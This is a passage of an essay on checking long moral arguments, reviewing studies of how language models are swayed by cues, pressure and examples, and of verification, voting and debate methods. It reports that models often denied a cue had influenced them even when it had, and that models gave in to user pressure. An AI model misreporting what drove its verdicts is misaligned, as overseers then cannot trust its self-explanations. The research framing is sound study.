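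None of these changes is a flip, because the case is different at every stage. It is sensible to refuse a doubtful claimant the wallet but hand it to someone with a knife. The scores also depend on which values compete at each stage. To find out whether the earlier stages sway a model, one would have to give one copy of it only the final stage and another copy all five stages in order, then compare their final verdicts. Wu and colleagues report that models without the history of earlier stages made short-term choices centred on care, while models with it adapted their values but were more coherent across stages. So the history seems to matter, though this doesn't establish that it leads models to accept things they would otherwise reject.

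### Turning reasoning on and off

None of these experiments with models varied how much the model reasoned. Wang and Koch changed the distance, source and number of opposing views, Geng and colleagues changed the conversation, and Wu and colleagues changed the dilemma. Huang and colleagues tried to overturn drifting and single-framework reasoning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva added persuasive sentences to everyday dilemmas. When a model changed its judgment, its reasoning may therefore have caused the change, limited it or made no difference.

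Blandfort and colleagues ran the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that the effect of reasoning depended on which short cue they added to the prompt. For models without a built-in reasoning setting, they compared a plain prompt with one asking for step-by-step thought. On average, adding a cue changed how often a model chose to save a given group by 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when the researchers only repeated the question. They also ran the test on BBQ, a collection of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes.

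| Cue | Effect of reasoning when choosing whom to save | Effect of reasoning on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure, such as the user's preference or an emotional appeal | 65% weaker on average | 5 to 26% weaker |
| A survey result, a rumour of what people prefer, or a claim about what a good AI would do | Weaker | Stronger |
| Three examples in which the smaller group was saved (on BBQ, examples favouring one group) | 223% stronger | 251% stronger |

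The percentages are changes in a cue's effect, measured in log-odds. Suppose that without reasoning, a cue raises the chance of choosing a group from 50 to 62 per cent. If reasoning makes the cue's effect 65 per cent weaker, the chance rises to only 54 per cent. If reasoning makes it 223 per cent stronger, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

The models' chains of thought suggest why examples became so influential. A reasoning model often treated them as clues to a hidden rule. After seeing examples in which right-handed people were saved, Grok looked for an assumption that would make right-handed people more valuable. This was an intelligent way to work out what the user wanted, but as a way to decide who should live, it was a rationalisation of the verdict in the examples. A model could mistake either task for the other, and reasoning for longer isn't enough for it to know which one it has.

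Of the significant effects on choices about whom to save, 17.7 per cent went against the cue, often with reasoning that mentioned fairness or discrimination. A model that saves fewer old people because a user asked it to save more is still being swayed by the request. In 78 per cent of the cases that went against the cue, the models correctly identified the cue when asked afterwards but denied that it had influenced them, so asking a model whether something swayed it is not a reliable check.

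Zhao and colleagues found a clearer effect of reasoning, but on exam questions rather than moral ones. Turning on thinking in the model under pressure reduced how often it adopted the wrong answer by an average of 3.4 percentage points when it saw only its opponent's message, and by 10.4 points when it also saw the opponent's chain of thought. The benefit may be smaller on moral questions, because a model that thinks can recheck the facts and return to its original exam answer, but it has no equivalent way to recheck whether it is better not to begin a life with more suffering than enjoyment.

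Both experiments compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, and Blandfort and colleagues used only a low reasoning setting. Neither experiment can show whether a model is easier to sway after 10,000 tokens of moral reasoning than after 500.

Sharing their reasoning also made models more persuasive. In one comparison, a model won its opponent over 46.3 per cent of the time when it kept its chain of thought private and 65.8 per cent when it shared it. But replacing the chain with an equal length of meaningless padding worked nearly as well, at 62.3 per cent, and repeating the conclusion worked better still, at 70.9 per cent. Content had some effect, since inserting a different model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4 per cent. Still, these models seem to have treated length as a reason to agree, whereas some people grow more cautious when an argument is long.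 A model reading a long argument for destroying habitat might therefore be responding partly to its length.

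## Ways to check a long chain, and what each can miss

If length alone can make an argument more persuasive, readers need tests that don't depend on how convincing it feels. They can check each step, look for other arguments for the same conclusion, argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion, or limit what they do based on the argument.

### Checking each step

In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a paper on training programs to check chains of thought, the checker reads the problem and the steps so far and decides whether the last step follows, assuming the earlier ones are correct. *PRISM* (2026), which uses a language model to check mathematical reasoning, also tells the checker to mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Suppose premise 2 of the wild-animal argument is false. The inference that most wild animals have lives better not begun still passes under the first rule,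 because it follows from the premises, but it fails under the second. The first rule is better for locating a mistake, and the second for seeing how much of the argument still holds.

Small questions are usually easier to judge than large ones, so checking a chain one step at a time can help considerably. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a chain of 20 steps has a 36 per cent chance of being free of errors. A checker that catches and repairs four errors in five lowers the risk to 1 per cent per step and raises the chance of an error-free chain to 82 per cent.

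Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps. In 1,000 steps containing 50 errors, it would catch 40 errors and wrongly flag about 48 correct steps, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. Suppose the author corrects every error caught. If they also spoil a correct step after one in five false alarms, the chance that a 20-step chain ends up error-free falls from 82 to 67 per cent. A reader who rejects any argument with a flagged step would reject 64 per cent of flawless 20-step arguments.

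The 82 per cent figure also depends on the checker being able to catch every kind of error. If half the errors come from beliefs the checker shares with the reasoner, and the checker misses all of those errors, the figure falls to 54 per cent. This is one reason for Roush's advice to give an argument to someone else.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, with the model judging its own arguments. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. When the model compared arguments written by people and gave a consistent answer, it agreed with human raters 93 per cent of the time where the raters' preference was strongest, but hardly more often than chance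 on close pairs.

| What the model did on other tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to write arguments that the model itself rated highly. Its verdicts became steadier but no better. Blind spots shared by the model as writer and as judge could explain this, but the researchers never trained it with a separate judge, so we can't tell whether that is the cause. Any judge of argument quality might have had the same effect, since a good argument can support a false conclusion.

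Moral arguments raise two more problems for a checker that examines only inferences. It can't test a basic premise, such as premise 3, and it can't flag a missing consideration, because no step mentions it.

*MoReBench* (2025) checks for omissions using criteria that experts wrote in advance for what good reasoning about each case should contain. Its 53 experts, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are domestic, such as whether to force down a friend's unappealing cooking. Others face an AI system, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each case has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit, and a second expert reviewed each set. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions.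 These criteria can expose omissions that a step checker would miss, but only ones that the experts thought of.

The researchers used a language model to grade the reasoning of 14 reasoning models. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. (These are averages of the individual models' scores; the paper's text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent.) Scores on the logical criteria ranged from 27 to 65 per cent. The models' overall scores barely correlated with their results on mathematics and programming tests, so a model that checks proofs well may not check moral arguments well.

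The largest model didn't score highest in any of the five families with several sizes. The researchers suspect this is because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. Without such a correction, an argument can score well by making many points.

In a further test, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers wanted this result because it suggests that the criteria don't favour one side. But it also means that readers can't use a high score to decide which conclusion to accept.

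### Reaching the conclusion by separate routes

Another check is to have several people or models reason about the question without consulting one another, and then take the majority verdict. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. If five chains are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is:

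10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If five independent chains are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time. With 101 chains, these figures become about 98 and 2 per cent, so voting makes a shared tendency to be wrong much worse. On moral questions, it is hard to know whether the chains are more often right or wrong. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral judgments of several models. It acknowledges the lack of an objective truth and compares the results with human judgments, which may have the same bias.

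Independence is also rare. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On the main set of questions, r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

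Models seem to make the same mistakes in other subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of such models agreed more often when both were wrong.

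People also learn from the same books and from one another. Five English judges in 1785 would probably all have supported the law that Bentham opposed, and their agreement would have been stronger evidence of their common upbringing than of whether the law was right.

Debate among models can remove whatever independence their judgments have. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed in the first round on 66 per cent of dilemmas. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they did so almost 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they did so only 40 per cent of the time. Yet in the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3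 per cent of dilemmas. These are older models without built-in reasoning, and the researchers ran each debate only once, but the differences are large.

Groups of models can also shift together during discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift towards accepting harm for a greater benefit, and *MAEBE* (2025) reports one towards the ends of the rating scale. So it is better to collect the models' verdicts before discussion begins.

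Even verdicts collected separately may depend on the same premise. If a model writes five arguments for destroying habitat and each assumes that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, an error in that premise undermines all five. Cluster thinking requires more varied arguments, including some that don't use that premise.

### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

Someone who has finished the wild-animal argument could spend the same amount of time building the best case for protecting habitat, trying as many candidates for each premise. They could then compare the weakest premises on the two sides. This should help because people who want a conclusion can usually find some argument for it.

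Suppose someone can build a convincing case for the right side of a question 80 per cent of the time and for the wrong side 60 per cent of the time, independently. If they start out undecided and build a convincing case for one side, they should be only 57 per cent confident that side is right. If they then try to argue the other side and fail, their confidence should rise to 73 per cent. If they succeed, it should fall back to 50 per cent.

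In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways to reduce bias in students with firm views about capital punishment. The students read conflicting studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from favouring the study they agreed with. It worked much better to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

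That experiment concerned evidence about a fact. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman told people to consider arguments on both sides of moral cases, the effects of order and wording didn't shrink. Perhaps the 1984 instruction worked because it told people exactly which comparison to make, whereas people asked only to consider both sides can do it badly.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes prompting models with the question in its title to reduce bias. A stricter method is to ask about the same choice in reverse. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer, and the model decides whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the model decides whether to intervene. Answering no both times shows a preference for doing nothing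 rather than a settled view about the deer.

Among eight models, the share of double noes, where a model answered no to both versions of a dilemma, ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for a small Gemma 3 model. Lee and colleagues had selected contested dilemmas, where double noes were more likely. The average was about 30 per cent on these and about 17 per cent on random samples from all 657 dilemmas they had built. Gemini also answered yes to both versions in 23 per cent of cases, far more than any other model, so a bias towards yes had partly replaced the bias towards no. Prompts that made models consider moral principles before answering reduced double noes and increased consistency overall, but double yeses sometimes rose as double noes fell.

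Reversing the question exposes a contradiction even when nobody knows the right answer. It can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, and it tests only the verdict. Testing the reasons requires a serious case for the opposite conclusion, which may be worse than the original case even if both get equal effort. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which drew mostly on moral and causal scenarios, found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If the opposing case is weak, its conclusion may be false, or the writer may be bad at defending it. Asking someone who believes that conclusion to write the case would help show which is true.

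A very skilful arguer can make both sides look equally strong when one is plainly right. A confident tone doesn't show which side is right either. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained learned to argue from every assigned framework in much the same decisive style.

### Believing a conclusion without acting on it

In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) proposes limiting what people do with the conclusions of long arguments. He distinguishes ideal theory, which is about what a perfect reasoner should do, from the practice of imperfect people, who often can't find the flaw in a plausible chain. He thinks they would be easy to fool if they acted on every argument they couldn't refute. But people who never question common sense can go along with moral disasters such as slavery.

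His first recommendation is to believe what the arguments support and to feel free not to act on those beliefs. He finds that his students reason worst about eating meat and giving to charity, because they feel they have to defend what they already do. Someone who can say "I should probably do more about this" has less need to rationalise.

The second concerns people who are unsure which moral view is right. For each option, they could multiply the good it would do if a view were true by their credence in that view, add up the results across views, and choose the option with the highest total. Chappell prefers worldview diversification, which gives each credible view a share of the resources roughly in proportion to their credence in it.

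Suppose a donor with £100 has a credence of 0.88 in a view that favours a charity for people and 0.12 in one that favours reducing wild-animal suffering. A pound given to the charity for people does 10 units of good if the first view is true and none otherwise. A pound given to reduce wild-animal suffering does 1,000 units if the second view is true and none otherwise. The expected good per pound is then 8.8 units for people and 120 for animals, so maximising expected good gives all £100 to animals. Diversification splits the money in proportion to credence, so animals get £12 however much good each pound would do.

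Chappell also rules out acts that common sense finds atrocious, such as political violence or stealing to give to charity, so the donor could not spend the £12 on burning down a forest. He does so because calculations in favour of breaking serious norms are usually mistaken, and the person doing them can't tell when theirs is the exception. He allows exceptions that common sense already recognises, such as lying to a murderer about where the victim is. He also rules out gambles that risk everything. For example, a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but someone who took ten such bets in a row would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of not losing everything.

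But some decisions can't be divided, such as whether a legislature repeals a law. Dividing resources by credence also ignores how much is at stake on each view. Chappell admits this is somewhat arbitrary, and isn't sure that stakes can count without one view getting everything again. People must also judge which views are credible enough for a share, so a motivated person can easily exclude an inconvenient one. A commenter on his post objects that ordinary maximising already spreads money around, because each extra pound given to a cause does less good. Another replies that few donors give enough for this to matter.

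*Getting on a different train* raises a broader difficulty for effective altruism, which is that once people accept even a little utilitarian reasoning, there is no clear point at which to stop. Diversification partly avoids this by spreading resources over several views instead of choosing one stopping point. But the ban on atrocious acts still sets a limit, and people use common sense to judge which acts are atrocious. In the United States of the 1850s, helping enslaved people to escape was a crime, and many people regarded it as theft. Chappell's rules would have let someone give money to abolitionists, but might have forbidden them to hide a fugitive.

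### The cost of strict checks

All four checks will stop some sound arguments. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), in which a model checked each chain of thought three times, describes the trade-off. If the checks are independent, accepting only chains that pass every check rapidly reduces wrong acceptances, and accepting any chain that passes at least one rapidly reduces wrong rejections, but neither rule does both.

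Suppose, as in the example about Bentham's contemporaries, that 10 of 200 surprising arguments are right, and that each check independently passes 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Checks an argument must pass | Right arguments accepted, out of 10 | Wrong arguments accepted, out of 190 | Accepted arguments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 57.0 | 12% |
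| 2 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 73% |

Requiring an argument to pass all four checks makes the accepted arguments fairly trustworthy but rejects about six of the ten that are right. Sound arguments for unpopular conclusions would probably do worse, because some of the checks partly measure popularity. Bentham's contemporaries would have outvoted him, and most of them would have found it easier to argue for the law than against it. If two of the four checks passed only 40 per cent of such arguments, one in ten would pass all four.

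Less is lost when a failed check only stops people from acting on the conclusion. A cautious country in 1785 could have kept its law for the time being and still printed Bentham's essay, so that others could look for the mistake in it.
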